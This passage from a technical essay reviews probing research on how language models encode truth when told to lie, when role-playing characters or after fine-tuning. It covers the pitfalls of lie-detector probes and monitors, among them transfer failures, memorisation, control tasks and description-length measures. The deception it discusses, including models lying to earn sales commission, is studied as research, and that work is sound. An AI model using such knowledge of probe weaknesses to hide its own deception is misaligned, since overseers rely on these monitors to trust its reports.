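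This reversal can occur even if the network encodes truth the same way throughout. As in Jayabahu's game, a truth probe trained only on honest prompts may have learned to detect the model's answer instead. If the last token late in the network encodes only the coming answer, the transferred probe gives inverted results on dishonest prompts, and a truth probe retrained on those prompts learns exactly the opposite direction. All the measurements would then match the third depth in the worked example, even though the network always represents the answer "true" along the same direction.

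The researcher can separate the two explanations by training one probe on all four combinations of instruction and truth. If this pooled probe succeeds at a layer where the transferred probe is inverted, that layer still has a signal that indicates truth in the same way under both instructions. If the pooled probe fails even though each retrained probe succeeds, that layer has no linear code for truth that is common to both instructions.

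*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used retrained probes and reached the opposite conclusion, that the truth survives the instruction to lie. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to judge statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" under truthful, neutral and deceptive prompts. The deceptive prompt called the model dishonest and told it to assess the statement incorrectly. For each prompt and layer, they trained a separate probe to predict the "True" or "False" that the instruction called for, using the last token before the reply. Accuracy was high under all three prompts and peaked near layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. Long and colleagues infer that the model's "factual signal is preserved" and that later layers only select the opposite word.

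In the deceptive condition, the probes cannot show whether the network encodes the truth or the prescribed output. The prescribed output is always the opposite of the truth there, so a probe for one is a probe for the other with its sign reversed, and the two are equally accurate. If the network worked out the truth at layer 10, then reversed it to get the answer and overwrote the original, a truth probe retrained at layer 14 would still score highly.

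Long and colleagues' result establishes the weaker claim that true and false statements remain linearly separable within the deceptive condition. This rules out loss in the sense of the worked example. The separation could come from a preserved representation of the fact or from the answer, and distinguishing the two would require a transferred or pooled probe. Long and colleagues acknowledge that their probes cannot causally prove that later layers select the opposite word.

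The models' failures to follow instructions could also help. When told to lie, Gemma still answered correctly for 16 per cent of plain statements and 44 per cent of negated ones, and Llama for 10 and 32 per cent. On these trials the actual answer differs from the prescribed one, so a researcher can check whether a probe follows the answer the model is about to give. But the truth and the prescribed answer are exact opposites on these trials too.

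Long and colleagues also measured the change with *sparse autoencoders*, networks trained to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary (16,384 features per layer for Gemma). For each prompt, they averaged the feature values over all statements, then compared the averages by distance, cosine similarity and the share of active features in common. In Llama, the truthful and deceptive averages diverged sharply around layers 10 to 15 and differed most at layer 16. The truthful and neutral averages stayed close at every layer, with a cosine similarity above 0.95.

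The comparison with the neutral prompt makes it less likely that any small change in wording would produce the shift. But a difference between averages does not measure changes in how the network encodes truth. In the worked example, true and false statements lie at opposite points, so equal numbers of each average to (0, 0) at all three depths, even when the truth direction has reversed. Only the shift of offset moves the average. The divergence at layers 10 to 15 may therefore show where the network begins to encode the instruction. Such information distinguishes lying from honesty, so it belongs on the discrimination curve at least as much as on the change curve.

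### What early truth probes detect

Truth can also coincide with other properties of the sentence. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on affirmative statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes separated true from false affirmative statements almost perfectly from layer 4. On negated statements, they had an AUROC close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, and they began to classify both kinds correctly only in the middle layers.

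A simple explanation for the failure is that the probe detects only whether the city and country, such as "Paris" and "France", belong together. A match makes a plain statement true but a negated one false, so such a probe would be right about every plain statement and wrong about every negated one.

Poulis and colleagues measured what share of the truth-related variation lay along each of two directions, one that reverses with *polarity* (whether a sentence is affirmative or negated) and one that doesn't. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction had a share of about 0.38 and the polarity-independent direction about 0.1. The shares were equal at layer 12, at about 0.33 each, and the polarity-independent direction dominated after that.

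This matters for the lying test because a study that used only affirmative statements would begin its change curve at layer 4. A flat curve from there to layer 10 would show only that the instruction to lie does not disturb the association between city and country, since the network may not yet have computed whether the statement is true. Including equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements in the training data, with half of each true, prevents this mistake.

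Harder statements became readable in later layers, as in Jayabahu's game. Probes could read the truth of simple facts in early to middle layers, but they could not do so for arithmetic equations or statements that required counting over five or six cities until much later layers. If a study used easy statements in one condition and hard ones in the other, this delay alone would produce a change in representation.

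Poulis and colleagues also compared truth directions with and without the question "Is the following correct?". For simple facts, the two directions became almost orthogonal, and transferred probes failed sharply at some layers, even though neither prompt told the model to lie. The prompts also ended in different tokens, but a control with the same final punctuation gave consistent results. Directions from differently worded versions of the request were highly aligned with one another. The honest baseline in a lying study should therefore include an instruction of the same form as the lying one. A second honest instruction, worded differently, shows how much change comes from rewording alone.

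### Truth directions that reverse during a conversation

Lampinen and colleagues studied how representations change when a conversation draws a model into a role, mainly using the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes-or-no questions, balanced so that "yes" was right half the time, and placed both possible answers after each question. They trained their probes on activations at the answer token, labeled by whether the answer was factually right, so a probe could learn how the network represents wrong answers as well as the ones the model would have given.

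In the first experiment, a user announces that today is opposite day and asks for reversed answers. Two example questions with false answers follow. A probe that had not been trained on this conversation cleanly separated right from wrong answers at the start. The separation shrank after the announcement and reversed after the examples. A probe for ethical judgements reversed in the same way.

Lampinen and colleagues recognised that their probe might have learned which answer the model ought to give rather than which is factual. For all later experiments, they therefore trained the probe on the general questions both with and without the opposite-day conversation. This pooled probe, described above, has to find a direction that indicates factual accuracy in both cases.

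They then gave Gemma two conversations it had not taken part in, formatted as though it had. In one, taken from earlier research, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. The researchers tested generic questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and questions specific to each conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?"

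The margin for generic questions stayed roughly constant. For the conversation-specific questions it became negative in both cases, so the pooled probe now scored the wrong answers as more factual than the right ones. The model's own answers changed on much the same questions:

| Share of right answers | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness | Chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
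| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

The chakras conversation is the clearer case because the right answer to a question about a model's consciousness is open to dispute. Gemma got 78 per cent of the chakra questions right before the conversation and none after it.

Behaviour and representation may match closely because the probe follows whichever answer fits the context. The opposite-day control stops the probe from following the model's answer in one game, where the reversal is explicit, but it may still do so when a conversation changes the fitting answer in some other way. Testing the probe on a second kind of reversal, such as an instruction to lie, would show how far the control extends.

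Several variations give evidence about what causes the change. When Lampinen and colleagues repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies, the margin reversed in much the same way. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. They also added an exchange at the end of the chakras conversation in which the model criticises its earlier replies. This moved the margin for chakras questions back towards the right answers, though not above zero, but unexpectedly reduced the margin for generic questions.

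Stories moved the margins much less than the conversations did. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun barely moved them, and a story about a conscious language model with the same name as the one under test moved them somewhat more. The stories and conversations also differed in content, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of being assigned the role. The consciousness story comes closest to isolating it because it shares a subject with one of the conversations.

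The layer analysis covers only the end of each conversation. The probe could read factuality reliably only from about layers 24 to 26 onward, and the reversal was already present there. The reversal remained fairly stable through the later layers, and the kinds of question stayed in the same order. The conversation may also have altered processing in earlier layers, but this probe cannot detect that. Below layer 24 it fails even on generic questions, so there is no baseline for comparison.

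Model size may also matter. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed similar but somewhat weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter one showed little change. Lampinen and colleagues could not separate the effect of size from the smaller model's weaker grasp of context. Qwen3 14B reproduced the opposite-day result, but it scored only 52 per cent on the consciousness questions without a conversation, so the team could not test it further.

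Lampinen and colleagues also tried steering with a different direction, taken from the token before the answer, which predicted whether the answer was "yes" or "no". Adding it made the model say "yes" more often without a conversation and in the consciousness conversation, but "no" more often after the chakras conversation. The same intervention can therefore have opposite effects in different contexts. As they point out, this does not show that the factuality direction at the answer token has any causal role.

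They interpret the results as role play, in which the network reorganises its representations to suit the part it is playing, rather than as a change of belief. The alternation in the argument and the similar effects of replayed and live conversations fit this reading. But they fitted probes only for factuality and ethics, not for role play itself. The experiment therefore gives a change curve but no discrimination curve, and cannot show whether the network encodes anywhere that it is playing a part.

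### Historical characters and their false beliefs

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found much less change. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters from the past, ten of them historical figures and five invented types such as a Victorian spiritualist, and repeated key experiments on Qwen 3 8B. For each character they sorted statements by whether they are true today and whether the character would have accepted them. Sturgeon and colleagues give these examples for Charles Darwin:

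| | Darwin would accept | Darwin would reject |
|---|---|---|
| False today | Era-believed: the luminiferous aether transmits light | Era-false: the Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Era-true: species evolve by natural selection | Era-disbelieved: the continents drift |

The main comparison is between era-believed and era-false claims. Both are false, so a probe that detects only truth should give them similar scores. If playing Darwin changes what the network represents as true, the score for the claim that the aether exists should rise relative to the score for the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth.

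Sturgeon and colleagues trained the truth probe on 800 true and 800 false statements in plain text. They then placed each test statement in the user's turn and read the activation at its last token. When the system prompt described a character, the model identified itself as that character every time, and the scores of era-believed claims rose relative to those of era-false claims for all 15 characters. But the rise was small compared with the gap between true and false statements, and the two groups' scores stayed close together.

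Fine-tuning the model on 300 answers in character gave a similar result. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, era-believed claims reached 0.43 in Llama and era-true claims reached 0.86. Training added only 0.05 to the era-believed score. Most of the 0.43 was there from the start, probably because outdated theories sound more plausible than ordinary falsehoods. When a user challenged the fine-tuned models, they defended era-believed claims just 14 per cent of the time. The model playing Darwin, for instance, stayed in character as it withdrew its claim about the aether, saying it was no physicist.

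Training on a narrow set of harmful examples, in this case bad medical advice, had larger effects. Such training can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, a tendency called *emergent misalignment*. In the Llama model trained this way, statements that denied historical atrocities or praised those responsible moved an average of 0.28 towards the true end of the scale. The model defended false claims 56 per cent of the time. Open Character Training, a more intensive way of instilling a character, had an effect between those of the other two methods on the probe measure.

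Sturgeon and colleagues contrast the cosine of 0.58 between the truth directions before and after the medical-advice training with a cosine of about 0.97 for ordinary character fine-tuning. But the first figure comes from layer 56 and the second from layer 30. At layer 56, the cosine is 0.82 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.40 for Open Character Training. The truth direction therefore rotated more under Open Character Training than under the medical-advice training, although the medical-advice training produced the larger shift towards truth. Rotation and changes in the scores of particular statements are separate effects, so one can't be used to measure the other.

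The same experiment also shows how much calibration can matter. After Open Character Training, scores from a retrained probe at layer 56 rose by 0.20 for era-believed claims relative to era-false ones. With the original probe and its original scale, the relative rise was only 0.04. When Sturgeon and colleagues kept the original direction but reset the 0 and 1 points using the trained model's activations, it was 0.39. Most of the shift therefore lay along the original truth direction, but the old scale understated it.

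At some layers, chat formatting alone changes the representation enough to make a probe trained on plain text useless. On ordinary statements in chat format, the plain-text probe had an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56 of Llama but performed at chance at layers 24 to 30. Sturgeon and colleagues report several results from layer 30, including the finding that role play did not specifically lower the scores of truths that were disbelieved in the character's era. These results deserve less weight than those from layer 56.

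### Whether the two findings conflict

One study finds that the network comes to score false answers as factual, and the other that it goes on scoring a character's false beliefs as false. They agree on the direction of the effect, since in both the claims that suit the role gain on others. The disagreement is about size, and the studies differ in too many ways to attribute it to role play itself:

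| | Lampinen and colleagues | Sturgeon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
| How the role arises | A conversation of several turns | A system prompt, biographical examples or fine-tuning |
| What they test | Answers to questions about the conversation's subject | Statements about the character's field and era |
| Token | The model's "yes" or "no" | The last token of a statement by the user |
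| Truth probe | Chat questions, with and without opposite day | Plain statements without chat format |

The choice of questions probably accounts for part of the gap. In the chakras conversation, the scripted model has already made claims about the subject of the test questions, but a system prompt for Darwin describes his era and manner and need not mention the aether. Adarsh and colleagues found that passages contradicting what a model had learned in training turned its truth direction further than passages that agreed with it, which suggests that explicit false claims in the context matter. Lampinen and colleagues' generic questions, on subjects the conversation never raised, hardly changed either.

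The token is another plausible cause of the difference. The character says a "yes" in the model's own turn but only hears a statement in the user's turn, and the network may represent whether the "yes" suits the character. Sturgeon and colleagues report that moving the statements into the model's turn did not significantly change their results, so the speaker alone is unlikely to explain the difference. However, they used whole statements rather than one-word answers to questions.

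The probes may also measure different things. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that theirs might track how coherent or likely a statement is. But they also trained a second probe to separate era-believed from era-false claims, and its direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003), so their truth probe probably doesn't just measure what the character would accept. Lampinen and colleagues ran no such comparison for their factuality probe, so it is harder to rule out that it measures agreement with the conversation.

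A direct comparison would use one model and one set of claims. The model would play Darwin under a system prompt in some runs and after a long conversation about the aether in others. The researcher would apply both probes to the user's statements and to the model's answers. If only the conversation reversed the scores, the cause would be what the context asserts. If both setups reversed the scores at the model's answers but not at the user's statements, the network would be representing the same false claim differently depending on whether that claim was about to be attributed to the character.

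## Measuring where the distinction can be read, and what the probe adds

A change curve shows how far an instruction to lie alters the encoding of truth, but not whether the network encodes that it is lying. A *discrimination curve* tests this by plotting how well a probe distinguishes lying from honesty on held-out data at each layer.

In the constructed example, the researcher divides the 40 topics into five groups of eight. At each layer, a probe learns from 32 topics (640 activations) and predicts the condition for the other eight. After each group has had its turn, all 800 activations have a prediction from a probe that never saw their topic. The probe is usually a logistic regression, which turns w·h + b into a probability of lying. Training finds the w and b that minimise

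½‖w‖² + C Σ log(1 + e^(−y(w·h + b)))

Here y is +1 for lying and −1 for honesty, ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and the summation is over the training activations. The first term is the *regularisation*, a penalty on large weights, and C sets how much the fit to the labels counts relative to this penalty.

The researcher should fix C, the token, the groups of topics and the score before seeing any results, and keep them the same at every layer. The size of the activations also affects how tightly a given C constrains the probe. Jayabahu used C = 1 without rescaling the activations. If the activations at layer 30 are ten times as large as those at layer 5, weights a tenth of the size give the same predictions with a hundredth of the penalty, so the same C constrains the probe less at layer 30. *Telling FIBS* avoids this by dividing each layer's activations by their typical length.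 *Cosine Misleads* (Zhang, Fang and Liang, 2026), a study of models that process images and text, rescaled each coordinate separately for each split of the data.

Plotting every layer is safer than picking the one that does best on validation data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, the usual selection procedure chose unusually early layers for two probes, which then only weakly or barely separated lies from honest answers in most evaluations. *Telling FIBS* avoids selection by fixing six depths in advance, from 30 to 90 per cent of the way through the network, but six points are too few to locate the layer where the distinction first becomes readable.

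### Labels and intervals

A probe's label can be either the instruction the model received or its behaviour, and the two agree only when the model obeys. With equal numbers of honest and lying instructions, Jayabahu calculates the agreement rate as ½[(1 − d_honest) + d_lying], where each d is the rate at which the model lies under that instruction. A model that lies 2 per cent of the time when told to be honest and 80 per cent when told to lie gives 89 per cent agreement. Because of the remaining trials, a probe that detects the instruction can be poor at detecting lies. Jayabahu trained probes to detect a deceptive instruction and used them to rank trials by whether the model had actually lied. Only two of the held-out wordings had enough trials both with and without lies, and the AUROCs were 0.607 and 0.080.

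Confidence intervals have to account for the similarity between statements on the same topic. The 95 per cent margin around an accuracy near 50 per cent would be about 3.5 points either way if the 800 predictions were independent, but about 15 points if all the predictions within a topic were right or wrong together, because there would then be only 40 independent results. To find where the real margin lies between these two values, the researcher can draw 40 topics at random with replacement, recompute the accuracy, and repeat this a few thousand times. The interval is the middle 95 per cent of the resulting accuracies.

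Testing many layers also makes it more likely that one will score well by chance. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* corrects for this with a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of depths tested (35 in that case). This is conservative, since neighbouring layers hold nearly the same information.

Matched pairs also make it easy to underestimate how well guessing can score. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, tried to decode the routes a model had not chosen in small symbolic worlds, and at first took 0.25 as the chance of getting both members of a pair right. Simulations showed that guessing could reach 0.50. Similarly, a lie probe that always gives opposite answers to the two versions of a statement, but in a random order, gets both right half the time. Scoring each activation separately against a chance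 level of 0.5 avoids the problem.

### A change makes its own condition readable

Suppose the discrimination curve rises at layer 15, where the encoding of truth also begins to change. The probe may be reading the change itself. For equal numbers of both conditions, the best possible accuracy of any classifier is

½ + ½D

where D is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two conditions assign to any one set of activations. If the activations are distributed differently in the two conditions, D is above zero and some classifier beats chance. A representational change can therefore make its own condition decodable, without any separate signal for lying.

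The two-dimensional example from the change curve shows how large this effect can be. Its truth direction turned by 18, 87 and 154 degrees at three successive depths, and nothing else differed between honesty and lying:

| Rotation of the truth direction | Best possible accuracy at telling lying from honesty | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 18° | 62% | 50% |
| 87° | 85% | 50% |
| 154° | 67% | 50% |

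The best accuracy falls again at the third depth because the lying clusters are moving onto the honest ones, with true and false swapped. A turn of 180 degrees would bring accuracy back to 50 per cent. This is the only case in which a complete reversal leaves the distribution unchanged.

Logistic regression avoids the problem here only because true and false statements sit at exactly opposite points, so the average activation is the same in both conditions. If the instruction moved only the true statements, the average would shift and a linear probe would detect it.

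Yang and colleagues trained a classifier that could be affected by this problem. At every layer, they projected each trial onto three directions, which separated true from false statements, the instruction to be honest from the instruction to lie, and successful from failed lies. The classifier used these projections across layers to distinguish honest answers, successful lies and failed lies with 90 per cent accuracy, compared with 33 per cent by chance. The truth direction rotates when the model lies, so this rotation could contribute to the classifier's accuracy.

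Failed lies followed the same path as successful ones when projected onto the instruction direction alone, so this direction reflects what the model has been told to do. Failed lies followed the path of the honest answers when projected onto the success direction.

One remedy is to remove the altered truth directions before training the lie probe. At each layer, the researcher uses the training topics to estimate the truth direction when the model is honest and when it is lying, finds the plane that contains both directions, and subtracts each activation's component in that plane. This would leave nothing in the two-dimensional example, but a residual stream of width 4,096 would still have 4,094 dimensions in which to look for the distinction.

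Subtracting a single direction may not be enough. Jayabahu removed the direction that distinguishes the two possible answer tokens at the output and retrained a truth probe, whose AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.997. The researcher should therefore keep retraining truth probes and removing the directions they find until truth probes fail in both conditions. If the lie probe still works, the distinction can be read separately from any linear code for truth, but a failure is harder to interpret because removing those directions may also have removed the distinction.

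The probe should also work on new topics, wordings and roles. Jayabahu cites an estimate from *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that 70.6 per cent of the variation in probe scores came from the pair of system prompts used for training. When Yang and colleagues kept a fifth of their system prompts out of training, their classifier's accuracy fell from 90 to 77 per cent. They conclude that the classifier relies on more than cues in the prompt, but the unseen prompts still asked for false answers.

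The test on roles is more demanding. In these prompts, the model had a goal, such as earning commission as a salesperson, but no instruction to deceive, and it sometimes deceived anyway.

| Training prompts | Tested on instructed lying | Tested on lying in a role |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed lying | 90% | 68% |
| Lying in a role | 76% | 82% |

Both transfers are far above chance, which is good evidence that the two kinds of lying have something in common. The shared feature could still be the rotation, which occurred in both. Yang and colleagues found a similar rotation when the model had to describe an object's position from another person's viewpoint. That task would make a useful control, because a classifier that detects rotation might respond to it, while one that detects lying should not.

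*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) goes further in removing cues from the instruction. It gives its probes the question and the model's reply but not the system prompt, trains them on instructed lies, and tests them on three other kinds. This design suits an auditor who sees only transcripts. Its drawback for testing what a model encodes is that a network processing the transcript without the instruction is no longer in the condition under study.

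### When the probe makes the comparison

The rotation example hints at a wider problem, which is clearest with just two coordinates. Let t be +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. Let a be +1 if the model is about to answer "true" and −1 if it is about to answer "false". The model is lying when the two differ:

| Statement | Coming answer | t | a | Lying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | "true" | +1 | +1 | no |
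| True | "false" | +1 | −1 | yes |
| False | "true" | −1 | +1 | yes |
| False | "false" | −1 | −1 | no |

Logistic regression stays at chance, as in the earlier case of two coordinates with matching or opposite signs. With equal numbers in each group, t and a both average zero among the lies and among the honest answers, so the best weight on each is zero.

No other linear probe does much better. A linear probe computes a score, w₁t + w₂a + b, and predicts lying if the score is above zero. The scores of the two lying groups add up to 2b, as do those of the two honest groups. To classify all four groups correctly, the probe would need the first sum to be positive and the second to be negative, which is impossible because they are equal. It can get three right, for instance by predicting a lie when t − a is greater than 1, but this misses the lies about false statements.

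A neural network with two hidden units classifies all four cases correctly. One unit computes t − a and replaces negative results with zero, and the other does the same for a − t. Their outputs add up to 2 when the model is lying and 0 when it is honest. The network will also work on new topics, because t and a mean the same thing there.

The language model encodes both the truth of the statement and the answer it will give, but it may never have compared them. If so, the probe made the comparison, and a researcher who reported only the small network's perfect score would credit the language model with a distinction that the probe computed. When a small network succeeds and a linear probe fails, it is safer to conclude only that the model encodes the information needed to make the distinction.

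*Telling FIBS* includes probes of this kind, and the probe at each layer has 256 hidden units. For a model of width 4,096, that means more than a million weights per probe. This size may be an advantage in a monitor, where the goal is to catch lies, whether the language model or the probe does the comparing.

Jayabahu's game has the same structure. The secret bit depends on both the prescribed answer and the listener's role, and neither determines it alone. A linear probe with access only to those two could not recover the bit, so the probes trained on both kinds of trial must use something more to score perfectly. The version with two queues uses the same idea to test when the model performs a computation. There the bit depends on which queue is longer and whether the rule selects the longer or the shorter one. A linear probe cannot combine those two facts, so its jump in accuracy from chance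 to 1.000 after layer 16 is evidence that the model had combined them by then. A small network used as the probe might have succeeded at an earlier layer by combining them itself.

A probe can also reach its target by elimination. Sion found that identifying the option a model had chosen could be enough to determine the unchosen option, which was the probe's target. In a follow-up, Sion matched pairs of worlds so that the choice and the representations of the candidates were identical but the right answer differed. A decoder with only that information can be right in at most one world of each pair. The probe, which read other activations, scored 0.521 (p = 0.18), which is no clear sign that it could find the unchosen option. In Sion's main test, on data kept sealed until a single final scoring, the probe got 2.0 per cent of pairs right, against 19.5 per cent for a baseline that used the text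 and the observed choice.

### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

A linear probe cannot compare two coordinates, but with thousands of coordinates it can memorise. Thomas Cover, an information theorist, showed in 1965 how to count the ways in which a flat boundary can divide a set of points. For N points in general position in D dimensions, the number of two-way labellings that some linear probe fits perfectly is

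2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, D)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. *General position* means that the points have no special alignment, such as three on one line in a plane.

The four groups in the last example are four points in a plane, so by the formula a line can produce 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. The other two are the labelling for lying and its reverse.

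When N is at most D + 1, the formula gives 2^N, so a linear probe can fit every possible labelling. The constructed example is well within this limit, with 640 training activations in 4,096 dimensions. Fitting the labels exactly means solving 640 equations with 4,097 unknowns, and these equations always have a solution when the activations are in general position. The probe's training accuracy is therefore uninformative. Even with 8,194 activations, a linear probe could fit exactly half of all labellings.

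Regularisation limits how much the probe uses this freedom but does not remove it. A linear probe given t, a and 4,094 coordinates of random noise can fit all 640 training labels, but it will be right only about half the time on new statements.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Testing a probe on held-out data does not rule out memorisation if items from the training data recur in the test data, as they do in many probing studies. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) examines part-of-speech tagging, where the same words appear in the training and test sentences. A probe that recognises the word "the" can learn its tag even if the network has not encoded any grammar.

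To measure this, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random and kept it wherever the word appeared. Only a probe that identifies words and memorises their tags can do well on this *control task*. They defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, and tested probes on ELMo, a language network that predates most transformers:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
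|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The first two probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the one with a hidden layer is much better at memorising arbitrary tags. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 removed much of that ability while barely reducing accuracy on real tags. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably help.

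Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe was more accurate on the first layer because word identities are easier to read there. A discrimination curve could mislead in the same way if early layers make the words of the instruction easy to recognise.

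The control task does not carry over directly to lying. If the researcher labels each of the 800 prompts "lying" or "honest" by tossing a coin, the labels of the held-out prompts are unrelated to those of the training prompts. Every probe will then be right half the time on average, whatever its size or input, so selectivity is just accuracy minus 50 percentage points and the control adds no information.

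If all the statements on a topic share one random label, the probe can memorise the labels. The researcher randomly assigns 20 of the 40 topics to each class, trains the probe on eight statements from each topic, and tests it on the remaining two. A probe that can identify a statement's topic and apply that topic's label will succeed. It may do very well, because by Cover's result it can fit any labelling of 40 topic averages in 4,096 dimensions. Every topic needs statements in both the training and test sets, since holding out whole topics would return the control's accuracy to 50 per cent.

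Such a control measures how much the probe can learn about topics at each layer. In the constructed example, the topic cannot reveal the condition, because every statement appears under both instructions, but the wording of the instruction can. If the study uses 20 wordings of the honest instruction and 20 of the lying one, the researcher can assign the 40 wordings to two classes at random, with half of each kind in each class, then train the probe on these classes and test it on new statements under the same wordings. If the probe reaches 99 per cent on these arbitrary classes, then 99 per cent on lying with familiar wordings is no evidence that it has found anything the wordings of the lying instruction have in common.

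### The case for the best available probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple probes. In their view, probing estimates the mutual information between a label T and a representation R, which is how much knowing R reduces uncertainty about T. A probe's cross-entropy on held-out data is the average number of bits needed to state a label given the probe's predictions, and it sets a lower bound:

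I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − cross-entropy

H(T), the uncertainty before seeing R, is 1 bit for two equally common conditions. If a probe has a cross-entropy of 0.3 bits, the activations carry at least 0.7 bits about the condition. A better probe raises the bound, so Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the best one they can train, however complex. In the example with t and a, the activations contain the full 1 bit about lying, so the linear probe's estimate of zero is wrong.

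Pimentel and colleagues also dispute Hewitt and Liang's evidence against complex probes. The probe with a hidden layer often labelled singular names such as "Environmental Systems" as plural, and Hewitt and Liang suspected that it was combining separate signs of plurality and of being a name. Comparing t with a involves the same kind of combination. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the complex probe made fewer errors overall, so its results are less misleading about what the network encodes.

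Their argument is of limited use here. Assuming that no two sentences produce the same vectors, a sentence's vectors contain exactly as much information about any label as the sentence does. The instruction to lie is in the prompt, so a perfect probe with access to every token position would identify the condition from the input embeddings onward. Its discrimination curve would be flat at 100 per cent, with no onset. Pimentel and colleagues accept this kind of conclusion and say that perfect probes can teach us only about language, not about the representations.

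They add that a simple probe may show whether information is arranged so that later computation can easily use it, and they call for a rigorous definition of this *ease of extraction*. The lying test depends on this kind of accessibility, so a linear probe is the better choice for drawing the curve. The objection still applies to claims that information is absent. A researcher who wants to say that a layer contains no information about lying should try the strongest probe available, and even then can say only that they found none with that probe.

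Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. The best possible solution to one is a lookup table that returns the tag seen in training and guesses the most common tag for new words. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, although memory is part of knowing a language. This objection is fair for probes that identify parts of speech, but weaker for probes that detect lying. A probe that has memorised 40 wordings has learned about the experiment's prompts, and the researcher has good reason to discount that.

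Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) raise a different difficulty in *Probing via Prompting*. If only the probe can learn a control task, accuracy on it should not depend on the representation. They tested this on GPT-2, an early language model, and on a copy with random weights. They used two ordinary probes and a prompting method, which trains artificial token vectors that lead the model itself to output the tag.

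| Probe | Trained GPT-2, real tags | Trained GPT-2, random tags | Random weights, real tags | Random weights, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 89.56% | 48.75% | 38.84% | 35.76% |
| Small neural network | 94.01% | 69.58% | 47.89% | 45.71% |
| Prompting | 94.28% | 74.48% | 13.14% | 7.66% |

All three methods were less accurate on random tags when the model's weights were random, and prompting's accuracy fell almost to zero. Accuracy on the control task therefore depends on both the probe and the representation. Prompting has the worst selectivity of the three on trained GPT-2, with a gap of 19.8 points, but judged by its performance on random weights, it learns the least by itself.

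Selectivity is still useful for comparing two probes on the same layer, where the representation is fixed. Between layers, selectivity can differ because wordings are easier to identify at one than at the other, even if the distinction is equally readable at both. Researchers should plot accuracy on the real and control tasks as two curves, because selectivity, the difference between them, doesn't show which one changed.

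### Counting the bits a probe needs

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) combines a probe's accuracy and complexity in one measure. In its thought experiment, Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. The better the activations predict the labels, the fewer bits she needs, but she also has to convey the probe.

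Their *online code* does this without sending any weights. Alice sends the first few labels at full cost. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next batch. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. If block i runs up to label tᵢ and the label has K possible values, the total is

t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block of labels | its activations, probe trained on earlier blocks)

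In the constructed example, the 32 training topics hold 20 activations each, and sending all 640 labels without a probe takes 640 bits. Suppose each batch doubles the number of topics sent. The table compares two invented layers whose probes end up equally good, at 0.1 bits per label:

| Topics already sent | Labels in the next batch | Bits, easy layer | Bits, hard layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
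| 1 | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 4 | 36 |
| 4 | 80 | 8 | 56 |
| 8 | 160 | 16 | 64 |
| 16 | 320 | 32 | 32 |
| Total | 640 | 82 | 228 |

The probe can learn the distinction from one topic at the easy layer but needs 16 topics at the hard layer. Its final accuracy could still be identical at both layers, and a discrimination curve based on accuracy would then not show the difference.

Voita and Titov also use a *variational code*, which sends the probe's weights explicitly but spends fewer bits on weights that need not be precise. They applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's tasks. These are the results for a probe with two hidden layers, with the variational code in thousands of bits:

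| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

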